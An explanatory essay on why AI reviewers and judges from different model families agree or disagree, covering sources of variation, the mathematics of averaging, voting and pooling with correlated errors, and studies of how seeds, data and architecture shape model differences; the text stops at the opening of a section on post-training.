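# Useful disagreement among AI models: how training data and training methods affect it, and what it adds to panels of AI reviewers

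## What it means for AI models to differ and to disagree usefully

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, such as answers, summaries or computer code. A few companies make the strongest ones, each with its own line of models, called a model family. OpenAI makes GPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and Alibaba makes Qwen. People now also use these models to judge work. An AI reviewer is a model that reads a scientific paper, a piece of code or another model's answer, and scores it or lists its faults.

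A single AI reviewer makes mistakes, so organisations often have a panel of several review the same item and then combine the results. A panel can consist of models from different families or repeated runs of one model. People who mix families usually expect models from different companies to detect different things. It is also reasonable to expect them to detect the same things, because the companies train on much the same text by similar methods.

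### Three reviews of one paper

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, a conference for papers with an AI system as first author. Three AI reviewers, built from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, did the first round of reviewing (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). All three used the same prompt, which the organisers had adjusted on older conference papers until the AI scores tracked those of human reviewers. Each model separately read all 253 complete submissions and scored each one from 1 to 6. The organisers then invited human experts to read the papers that averaged 4.0 or higher.

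Agents4Science's data page, *Paper Submissions*, describes the conference's panel as "three independent AI reviewers". Their independence matters a good deal to an author who reads the reviews, but it hardly matters when the author can check a complaint by rereading the paper. For example, all three reviewers of one submission reported that the abstract did not match the rest of the paper, and one cited conflicting claims about which gene was the best marker for predicting the course of a disease.

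Suppose instead that all three reviews approve a statistical method that the author cannot easily check. The method may be sound, or it may be a common mistake that appears in thousands of published papers and tutorials in all three models' training data. The reviews would look the same either way, but if the method is a shared mistake, the three approvals are closer to one opinion repeated three times. The organisers' procedure guarantees that no reviewer saw another's scores, but this independence is limited because the models may already have had much in common before they read the paper.

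### How a language model comes about

Training begins with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network receives text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and styles of argument. It also learns common errors, because pretraining teaches it to predict what people write, true or not.

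A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or follow a reviewing form. Post-training, which covers the later stages of training, shapes its behaviour. Developers show the model examples of good answers to imitate. They also collect judgements from people or other AI models about which of two answers is better, and train the model towards the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Companies aim post-training at different targets. Anthropic describes the post-training of its model Claude Opus 5 as aimed at the values in "Claude's constitution", a document the company wrote for that purpose. Pretraining can also affect behaviour, however. OpenAI credits the better alignment of its GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in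 reinforcement learning.

Chance also makes models differ. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If a developer repeats a run with the same data and method but a different seed, the second model will have different weights and will answer some questions differently.

A single trained model can give different answers to the same question. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. For example, after the words "the sample size is", a model writing a review might give "adequate" a 60% probability and "small" 40%. One run can draw "adequate" and another "small", and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, one review can end up favourable and the other unfavourable. A setting called temperature controls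 how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should give identical answers.

In practice, a model's answers to the same prompt still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the main cause to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Even a far smaller difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. A user can therefore get a different answer only because the number of other people using the service has changed.

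### Three kinds of disagreement

Two reviews of the same paper can therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with the paper. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, divides the variation among courtroom judges into occasion noise (the same judge decides differently on another day), level noise (one judge is harsher overall than another) and pattern noise (judges rank the same cases differently because of their values and tastes). A slightly different division is more helpful for AI reviewers. It groups harshness and taste together as differences in standards, and adds a category for differences in what reviewers know or notice.

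**Random variation between runs.** An AI reviewer that compares the same two answers twice may prefer the first answer on one run and the second on the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an analysis of AI judges, distinguishes this instability from disagreement between judge models. A switch suggests that the model had no firm preference, but otherwise adds no information about the answers. Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs gives a steadier result but doesn't remove the model's biases. If the model tends to favour whichever answer comes first, the majority over ten runs in the same order will tend to favour that answer too.

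**Strictness and taste.** At Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. When GPT-5 gives a paper 3 and Gemini gives it 5, both may well rank it the same against the other submissions. Replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one would lift more papers over the 4.0 bar without adding any information about them. The usual statistics can hide this problem. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, points out that this misses differences in strictness, so two judges with equally good correlations can score more than a full grade step apart on each criterion.

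Judges can also differ in taste, which can reverse a ranking as well as shift scores. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 AI judges which of two replies to a question about home workouts was better. Eight chose one reply and 11 chose the other. Yet all 19 found reply B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently about insight found reply A more insightful. The judges recognized the same qualities but weighted them differently. Such a split is useful to know about if the replies are meant for a varied public, but neither side has found an error that the other missed.

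**What a model knows or notices.** In one Agents4Science submission, the text reported a value of 0.0148 for R², a measure of how well a statistical model fits its data, while a table gave 0.005. An AI reviewer pointed this out. If the other reviewers of such a paper read past the mismatch, the disagreement is useful in a way that a gap in scores is not: the author can compare the two numbers, see that the complaint is right and correct the paper. ("Notice" here means only that the model's output names the fault.)

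Of the three, only differences in what models know and notice reliably add information about the item under review. Random variation sometimes does, because a second run may find a fault that the first missed, but rerunning a model cannot reveal a fault that it has no means of recognising. Random variation also means that one catch by one reviewer does not prove a lasting difference between models, since the same reviewer might miss the fault on a second run and another model might then catch it. To attribute a panel's gains to its mix of model families, researchers have to compare the panel with an equal number of runs of one model.

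Real disagreements also tend to have a mix of causes. Bianchi and colleagues quote a Gemini review that praised a submission as "technically flawless", where the human reviewer found the experiments incomplete and suspected that only the favourable ones had been reported. Gemini may have missed the gap, or may have been inclined to praise whatever it read. A score alone could not show which, but a written list of faults gives a better chance of finding out, so we learn little about what models notice from experiments that record only scores or verdicts.

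### Three uses of a panel

The value of a difference also depends on what happens to the outputs. People combine models in three main ways.

In checking, one model does the work and another looks for mistakes in it. In April 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting company, introduced a checking tool called Rubber Duck. When a Claude model writes the code, a GPT model reviews its plans and its work. In one case the reviewer caught a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which dropped three of four categories from every search without an error. Microsoft offers a similar setup for research reports, in which GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it.

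In *voting or averaging*, several models judge the same item and a rule combines their judgements into one. Examples are the 4.0 threshold at Agents4Science and a majority vote on whether an answer is correct.

In pooling, several models search the same item, and the user keeps everything that any of them finds. Microsoft's Model Council comes close to this. It gives the same question to GPT and Claude, keeps both reports in full, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ, and what only one of them contributed.

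An invented example shows how much the results of voting and pooling can differ. Two panels of three reviewers check a paper with ten real faults. Each reviewer finds four of the faults and raises two false alarms. In the first panel, all three reviewers list the same things. In the second, one real fault appears on all three lists, but the lists have nothing else in common, so together the reviewers find all ten faults.

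| Panel | Pooled: anything that one reviewer lists | Majority: only what two or more list |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical reviewers | 4 real faults, 2 false alarms | 4 real faults, 2 false alarms |
| Three very different reviewers | 10 real faults, 6 false alarms | 1 real fault, 0 false alarms |

Because the reviewers differ, pooling their findings catches six more real faults, but it also adds four more false alarms that somebody has to sort out. The majority rule removes every false alarm, along with nearly every true finding. Neither rule is better in general, since an editor who wants a short list of safe objections would choose the majority rule, while an engineer who must not ship a dangerous bug would choose pooling. A yes-or-no verdict has no list of findings to extend, so differences among reviewers help only when the mistaken reviewers are in the minority on that item. The next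 section gives the formulas.

A checker's usefulness depends on how many of the writer's actual mistakes it recognises. Its other knowledge goes unused. Its objections must also be right often enough to be worth considering, since a writer that accepts a wrong objection will spoil good work. A much weaker model from another company may differ from the writer in many ways and still be a poor checker.

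### Why one might expect different blind spots, or the same ones

GitHub argues for mixing model families because a model that reviews its own output has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". A model from another company should have different ones. *The Star Chamber*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, makes the same argument about code review. It suggests that Claude might catch an architectural problem but miss a performance problem, while GPT might flag a security hole but overlook unidiomatic code. These examples are hypothetical, and the post compares the models to human colleagues, who also notice different things.

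The companies' summaries of their training data, which the European Union's AI Act requires them to publish, give this expectation some support. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists material from partners, tasks that the company created with experienced professionals, and synthetic data (text that AI models write for use in training) from its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists sources including licensed datasets, physical texts that the company acquired, and synthetic data from Anthropic models that it never released. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the company also used its own Gemini 3 models to generate training data. Each model family thus learns partly from its own earlier members, which could preserve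 its peculiarities.

The same documents also give reason to expect shared blind spots. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each reports more than ten trillion tokens of text in total. Google names no dataset but describes similar material (public web documents, code, and educational and legal sites). A misconception common on the web is probably in all three companies' training data. Their training methods also look broadly similar. Google lists instruction examples, preference data and reinforcement learning, and the other two describe close equivalents. OpenAI adds that some of its synthetic data came from unnamed third-party models, and such data can pass habits from one model family to another.

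Nobody outside the companies can work out from these summaries how large the overlap is. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed 38 of them for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers mention well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, and none lists the specific websites it crawled.

Even a full list of the texts that models were trained on would not show whether they will make the same errors. The same text can affect models differently after different post-training, and models can fail together for reasons unrelated to training. For example, if a paper's central result depends on a file that the authors never submitted, every AI reviewer will miss an error in that file, no matter who built the reviewer. Models can also share some errors and differ on others. Three models might all accept the same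 popular but faulty statistical test, while only one of them might compare the number in the text with the number in the table.

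## How disagreement turns into a better result: the mathematics

How much a panel gains from using different models depends on how much the models' errors overlap and on how the user combines their outputs. The mathematics is simplest when the outputs are numbers, such as scores for a paper, and the user averages them.

### Averages

Suppose three reviewers estimate a quantity whose true value is 8, and their estimates are 6, 8 and 13. The average is 9, which is off by 1, so its squared error is 1. (Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and gives large errors more weight.) The squared errors of the three estimates are 4, 0 and 25, with a mean of 9.67. Their squared distances from the average are 9, 1 and 16, with a mean of 8.67, called the spread, which measures how much the reviewers disagree. The squared error of the average is exactly the mean squared error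 of the estimates minus the spread (1 = 9.67 − 8.67).

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the general rule:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

To prove it, let x be one member's estimate, m the average and t the truth. The member's error, x − t, is the sum of x − m and m − t. Squaring that sum gives

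(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Taking the mean over all members removes the middle term, because the distances above and below an average cancel out. The members' mean squared error therefore equals the spread plus the squared error of the average. Subtracting the spread from both sides gives the rule.

The spread is never negative, so the error of the averaged answer is never larger than the members' average error. The averaged answer can still be worse than the best member's. In the example, one reviewer had the exact answer, and averaging moved the result away from it. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. When all the members agree, the spread is zero and averaging gains nothing.

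A user can calculate the spread without knowing the truth. A large spread means that at least some members are far off, because the members' mean squared error can't be smaller than the spread. But a small spread doesn't guarantee that the members are accurate. If the truth is 8 and the estimates are 9, 10 and 11, the average misses by 2 even though the spread is only 0.67.

Krogh and Vedelsby concluded, "We want the networks to disagree!", as long as the disagreement does not make the individual networks worse. Otherwise, the average can become less accurate. If the estimate of 13 becomes 16, the spread grows from 8.67 to 18.67, but the members' mean squared error grows more, from 9.67 to 22.67, so the squared error of the average rises from 1 to 4.

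In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extended the rule to several other measures of error, including cross-entropy, a standard measure for predicted probabilities. Each measure needs its own kind of average, and for cross-entropy it is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For right-or-wrong verdicts, they proved that the benefit of disagreement always depends on which answer is correct, so it can't be calculated from the verdicts alone. They complain that people have "erroneously cited" the original rule as the reason why all ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are combined) work.

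Their theory also explains why a mixed panel can reduce bias when repeated runs of one model cannot. Repeated runs share the model's biases, whereas members of different kinds can have different biases, which may partly cancel. Suppose the correct answer is 8, one model's runs average 11 and another's average 6. More runs will not bring either model's average closer to 8, but an equal mix of the two averages 8.5. If the second model's runs average 10 instead, the mix averages 10.5, and the user would do better with the second model alone.

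More diversity does not guarantee a better panel. In one of Wood and colleagues' experiments on classifying handwritten digits, groups of small neural networks disagreed more than groups of larger networks did but performed worse, because the larger networks were individually better.

### Votes by independent voters

Users can combine verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect" by majority vote, though they cannot average them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem in its modern form. It assumes that there are two options, that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows (in odd numbers, to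 avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%.

For example, suppose three independent voters are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With nine such voters, the majority is right 90% of the time.

Adding two voters to a panel changes the result only if the majority led by one vote and both new voters side with the minority. If each voter is right 70% of the time, these reversals correct a wrong majority 7 times for every 3 times they overturn a right one, so the larger panel is right more often. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the panel less accurate. A panel of three is then right 35% of the time, and a panel of nine 27%.

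Even ideal panels often split, so a split vote is not a sign that a panel has failed. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time are unanimous only 37% of the time. They are right 93% of the time when unanimous, but when they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that among 20 independent advisers with 90% accuracy, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases.

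### Votes by voters who make the same mistakes

Voters who never influence one another, like the AI reviewers at Agents4Science, can still be right or wrong together because of common causes (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term), such as shared evidence, concepts and methods.

Suppose that one paper in six uses a popular but faulty method, and that each reviewer judges those papers correctly only 20% of the time and the other papers 80% of the time. Within each group of papers, the reviewers' errors are independent. Each reviewer's overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of three is right 76% of the time, instead of the 78% it would reach if all errors were independent. A majority of nine is right 82% of the time instead of 90%. No panel of such reviewers can get past 83%, however large, because a large panel is almost always wrong about the papers with the faulty method.

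The error correlation measures this kind of overlap. If two voters are each wrong on 30 of 100 items and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 9 items. At a correlation of 0.39, they will both be wrong on about 17, and at a correlation of 1, they will be wrong on the same 30.

A short calculation converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, and let k voters have accuracy p and error correlation r. The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), and each pair of voters adds a further amount because their votes move together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the resulting variance for the share of right votes:

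p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r)

For n independent voters, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The effective votes are the value of n that makes the two variances equal:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. At that correlation, the number of effective votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. If the panel grows and the correlation r stays the same, the number approaches 1/r, or about 2.6.

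| Error correlation | 3 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When voters' errors are highly correlated, finding voters with less similar errors helps far more than adding similar ones. Going from 9 voters to 100 at a correlation of 0.39 adds about a third of an independent vote, while lowering the correlation among the original nine to 0.1 would add nearly three.

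*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), an analysis of AI trading signals, gives an extreme case. Three signals had an error correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal, compared with the 64.9% expected if they had been independent.

The number of effective votes does not determine how often the majority is right, however. *Unanimously Bullish* points out that the accuracy of a three-voter majority also depends on how often all three are right together, which the correlations between pairs do not determine. For three voters with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.39 between each pair, the majority could be right anywhere from 57% to 83% of the time. It does worst when errors come in pairs, so that two wrong voters outvote the third. It does best when voters are wrong either alone, and are outvoted,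 or all together. A standard statistical model of correlated votes, which *Unanimously Bullish* also uses, gives 72%. The number of effective votes is a good summary of how much a panel's members duplicate each other, but the panel's accuracy has to be tested directly.

Correlation also limits what very large panels can achieve. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, treat each model's answer as the result of a hidden score, which combines a component common to all the models with a component of its own. If the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then even the best way of combining an unlimited number of votes leaves an error rate of

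Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, this comes to about 12%. Adding models thus removes less than half of the 20% error rate that each one has alone. (The correlation between hidden scores is not the same number as the error correlation in the table, and is usually higher.)

### Why a vote can lose to its best member

Condorcet's theorem assumes equally good voters, but real panels mix strong and weak models. Suppose three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right if the best voter is right and at least one of the others agrees (0.9 × 0.84 = 75.6%), or if the best voter is wrong and both of the others are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 3.6%). The total is 79.2%, well below the best voter's 90%, because the two weaker voters outvote the best voter's correct answer in 14.4% of cases and correct its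 mistake in only 3.6%.

Weighting the votes solves this problem if the user knows how accurate each voter is. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that the best rule for independent voters is to weight each vote according to the voter's ability. With two options, the weight is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. The 90% voter has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, while a 60% voter has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. Two 60% voters can't outweigh the 90% voter, so the panel always gives the 90% voter's answer and is right 90% of the time. Six 60% voters would all have to agree to overrule that voter.

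Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models' errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models available. A weaker model is a better choice than a stronger one only if the stronger one's errors overlap too much with those of the rest of the panel. They give the example of a medical question that a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly, while a group with an average of 81%, made up mostly of GPT models, got it wrong. A single question doesn't show how often this happens.

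In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best of them alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure includes lucky guesses, and a user who doesn't know the answers cannot tell which model to believe. Weak models probably explain part of the vote's lower score. The models also shared many errors. When they failed a question, they agreed on the wrong option 87% of the time on average.

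That agreement matters because wrong answers can otherwise scatter. When there are more than two options, the correct answer needs more votes than any other, not a majority. Suppose independent voters choose among five options and are right 40% of the time, with their wrong votes spread evenly over the other four options. Each wrong option then gets about 15% of the vote, and a large panel will almost always pick the right one. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that such scattering can make a vote much more accurate than Condorcet's two-option formula predicts. But if the voters who are wrong all prefer the same option, it gets up to 60% of the vote and wins.

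### Two checkers, one error

When two models check the same claim separately and at least one of them objects, somebody can look into it. The dangerous case is an error that both of them make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often that happens. If the checkers' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their error correlation is r, then

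probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap due to correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the extra overlap divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For a right-or-wrong outcome, the standard deviations are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

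If two checkers each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent (r = 0), both are wrong 1% of the time. At r = 0.3, both are wrong 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of the time, so the second checker exposes 63% of the first one's errors instead of 90%.

Accuracy and independence are therefore separate ways to reduce shared errors. The table keeps the first checker's error rate at 10% and varies the second checker.

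| Second checker's error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 4.4% |

A second checker with a 30% error rate makes more of the same mistakes as the first checker than a second checker with a 10% error rate would, even though the 30% checker's mistakes are much less correlated with the first checker's.

Two checkers also cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. They would both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and at most 5% of the time if they were not. Two pairs of checkers with these same error rates can therefore differ tenfold in how much they let through.

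The same principle applies when one model writes an answer and another decides whether to accept it. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a writer gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the accepted answers are correct. If the checker shares more of the writer's misconceptions and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, it accepts 18 of them, and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 78%. Testing the checker on other writers' mistakes may not reveal this difference.

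### Pooling findings

In pooling, a fault escapes only if every reviewer misses it. If three reviewers each find 60% of the faults, each misses 40%. With independent misses, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so their coverage is 94%. In general, for independent reviewers,

coverage = 1 − (the product of the reviewers' miss rates)

If the reviewers all find the same faults, their coverage stays at 60%. Less accurate reviewers don't reduce coverage, because one reviewer missing a fault doesn't cancel another's discovery of it, whereas in a vote it could.

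Knowing that a model finds 60% of faults on average is not enough to predict how much a second run would add. A model might never recognise a quarter of the faults and find each of the others 80% of the time. It would then find 60% of all faults per run. Three runs would find 74%, and no number of runs could find more than 75%. Three different models that each find 60%, with unrelated misses, would together find 94%. But if the different models all fail to recognise the same quarter of the faults, they cannot find more than 75% either.

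Pooling also collects every false alarm. Suppose that each of three independent reviewers finds a real fault 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound item 10% of the time. The table compares three rules for flagging an item, using 1,000 items of which 100 are faulty.

| Rule for flagging an item | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer objects | 94 of 100 | 244 of 900 | 28% |
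| At least two object | 65 of 100 | 25 of 900 | 72% |
| All three object | 22 of 100 | 1 of 900 | 96% |

Accepting any objection catches the most faults, but nearly three-quarters of the flags are wrong. The reviewers' independence contributes to both results. If all three made the same false alarms, the panel would flag only 90 sound items instead of 244. A diverse panel therefore needs an easy way to check its findings more than a uniform panel does.

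*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) found the same trade-off in practice. Three classifiers, all built on one AI model but given different inputs, identified which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Accepting a positive from either of two classifiers caught the largest share of those speakers, 85.4%. Requiring two classifiers to agree made positives the most reliable, with 93.0% correct. A majority vote of all three was right about 87.7% of speakers, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier. Independent classifiers with the same accuracy would have reached 94%, so the three classifiers' errors must have overlapped considerably, although the paper describes the correlation between them as weak.

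The best voting rule depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which accepted or rejected items in four tasks, including code review and fact verification. For each committee, they set the number of approvals required for acceptance according to the relative seriousness of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. On items not used to choose the rule, this reduced the average error, weighted by seriousness, by about 16% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of the reduction came from adapting the threshold to the seriousness of the mistakes and to each model's error rates, and the rest came from accounting for correlations between the models.

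## Which parts of training make models differ, and which make them alike

How much two models' errors overlap depends on how developers built the models. The clearest way to learn which steps matter is to train several models that differ in only one respect and compare their answers. Such experiments are expensive, and the companies with the strongest models rarely publish them, so most of the evidence comes from small language models and image classifiers.

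### A new seed

The smallest change a developer can make to a training run is to use a different random seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* for five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They made nine new runs of each size, 45 in all, and compared them with the five originals. Every run used the same code, settings and collection of English text, but different starting weights and document order.

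The seed hardly affected overall accuracy. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden jumps in prediction error during training. Individual answers varied far more. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two runs agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If the runs choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about five questions in eight. However, these models are weak, and a model that is close to guessing may change its answer for almost any reason.

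Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar rise and fall when they compared the probabilities that runs of the same models gave to the next token. At the start, every run gives all tokens nearly the same probability. By step 256 of 143,000, the runs have learned how common each token is, and their predictions are very similar. Each run then begins to use the surrounding text in a different way, and their predictions grow apart until about step 2,000, even though all the runs are improving. After that, the predictions slowly become more alike again. This happens faster in larger models, while runs of the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

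The runs agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Chance therefore seems to affect what a small model writes about unusual subjects more than how it builds a sentence.

Some effects of the starting weights disappear during training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the starting weights in image classifiers. With one slow training procedure, this changed test accuracy by up to 26.5 percentage points, even though every network had learned its training images almost perfectly. With a well-tuned standard procedure, the difference disappeared. But this result concerns only overall accuracy, and the Pythia runs show that two models can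 be equally accurate and still give different answers.

### A new seed compared with new data

To compare the effect of chance with the effect of data, researchers need several training runs on each of several collections of text. *DataDecide* (2025) provides these in a suite of language models with up to a billion weights, pretrained on 25 collections. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three pretraining runs for each collection and applied the same post-training to each run twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model refused each of about 3,200 requests and correlated the refusal rates of every pair of models.

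Two models built on the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.98 in which requests they refused. The correlation fell to 0.81 for two runs on the same data with different seeds, and to 0.78 for two models pretrained on different data. Repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.84, because the hardware does not carry out its calculations in exactly the same way each time. Which requests a model refused therefore depended much more on the particular pretraining run than on the training text.

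Differences between data collections accounted for about half of the variation in how often models refused overall. If these models were reviewers, the choice of data would have changed how strict they were more than which items they treated differently.

Seeds may matter less for factual errors than for refusals. Many of the 25 collections are also differently filtered versions of public web text, so a company with large amounts of licensed or private material could produce a bigger difference.

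### Data, architecture and objective

Research on image classifiers gave an early reason to expect that models trained differently would make different errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers with a standard one. Some differed from it only in their random start, while others differed in their training settings, architecture (the layout of the network), objective (what training rewards) or dataset. The main comparison used models with accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that differences in skill would not distort the result.

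When two models' training methods differed more, there were more test images that only one of them classified correctly, and combining the two worked better. The standard model was right 76.5% of the time and the model trained most differently from it 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%.

The combination worked because the models had different strengths. In one pair, a model trained to match web images with their captions was better at man-made objects, while the standard model was better at nature. When only one model was right, it was usually the more confident of the two, so the combination used its answer. Even much weaker models helped if their training was different enough. Combining a classifier that was 82.9% accurate with models that were each at most 77.4% accurate raised accuracy to as much as 86.7%.

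These changes were in the errors themselves, and the gains were large. But the most dissimilar image models tended to have both different training objectives and different datasets, while today's leading language models all learn to predict the next token from data that includes much of the same web text. So the differences that helped most in Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' experiments are smaller or absent among language models.

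Shared training data does have a detectable effect on language models. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open models the beginnings of 250 texts on subjects such as geography, history and code, and recorded the 20 tokens that each model ranked most likely to come next. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one list. They then subtracted the overlap that unrelated texts produce.

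| Relationship between two models | Overlap beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining data, separate training | 0.35 |
| One built from the other by further training | 0.33 |
| Same model line, different size | 0.28 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

The architecture made little difference. Another organisation trained a recurrent network on the same text as Pythia, and it was as similar to the Pythia models as they were to one another. Its design is quite different from theirs, because it carries a running summary forward as it processes text. The similarity also appeared before the models had learned many facts. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models of different sizes already had an overlap of 0.25, although the correct answer to a factual prompt was among a model's 20 most likely tokens only 2% of the time.

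*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) likewise reports that models of three architectures go through the same phases of behaviour during training. However, none of this work measures errors, and two models can assign high probability to the same 20 tokens but still choose different ones.

These results are compatible with Chang and colleagues' findings. Their 150 models shared an architecture and a post-training recipe, so even the pairs trained on different data had a lot in common. The unrelated models in *TokenPrint* came from different developers and differed in many ways.

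Models' internal workings also suggest that the pretraining run matters more than later training. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. Agreement was 0.97 between a pretrained model and its post-trained version, 0.82 between Pythia runs with different seeds, and 0.76 between models from different laboratories with different data. The seed comparison used longer documents, so the 0.97 and 0.82 are not strictly comparable. Even a small internal change can greatly alter a model's answers, as post-training does.

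### How post-training narrows a model's answers

A pretrained model can continue a text in many ways. Post-training makes some of them much more likely than others, usually in three steps.

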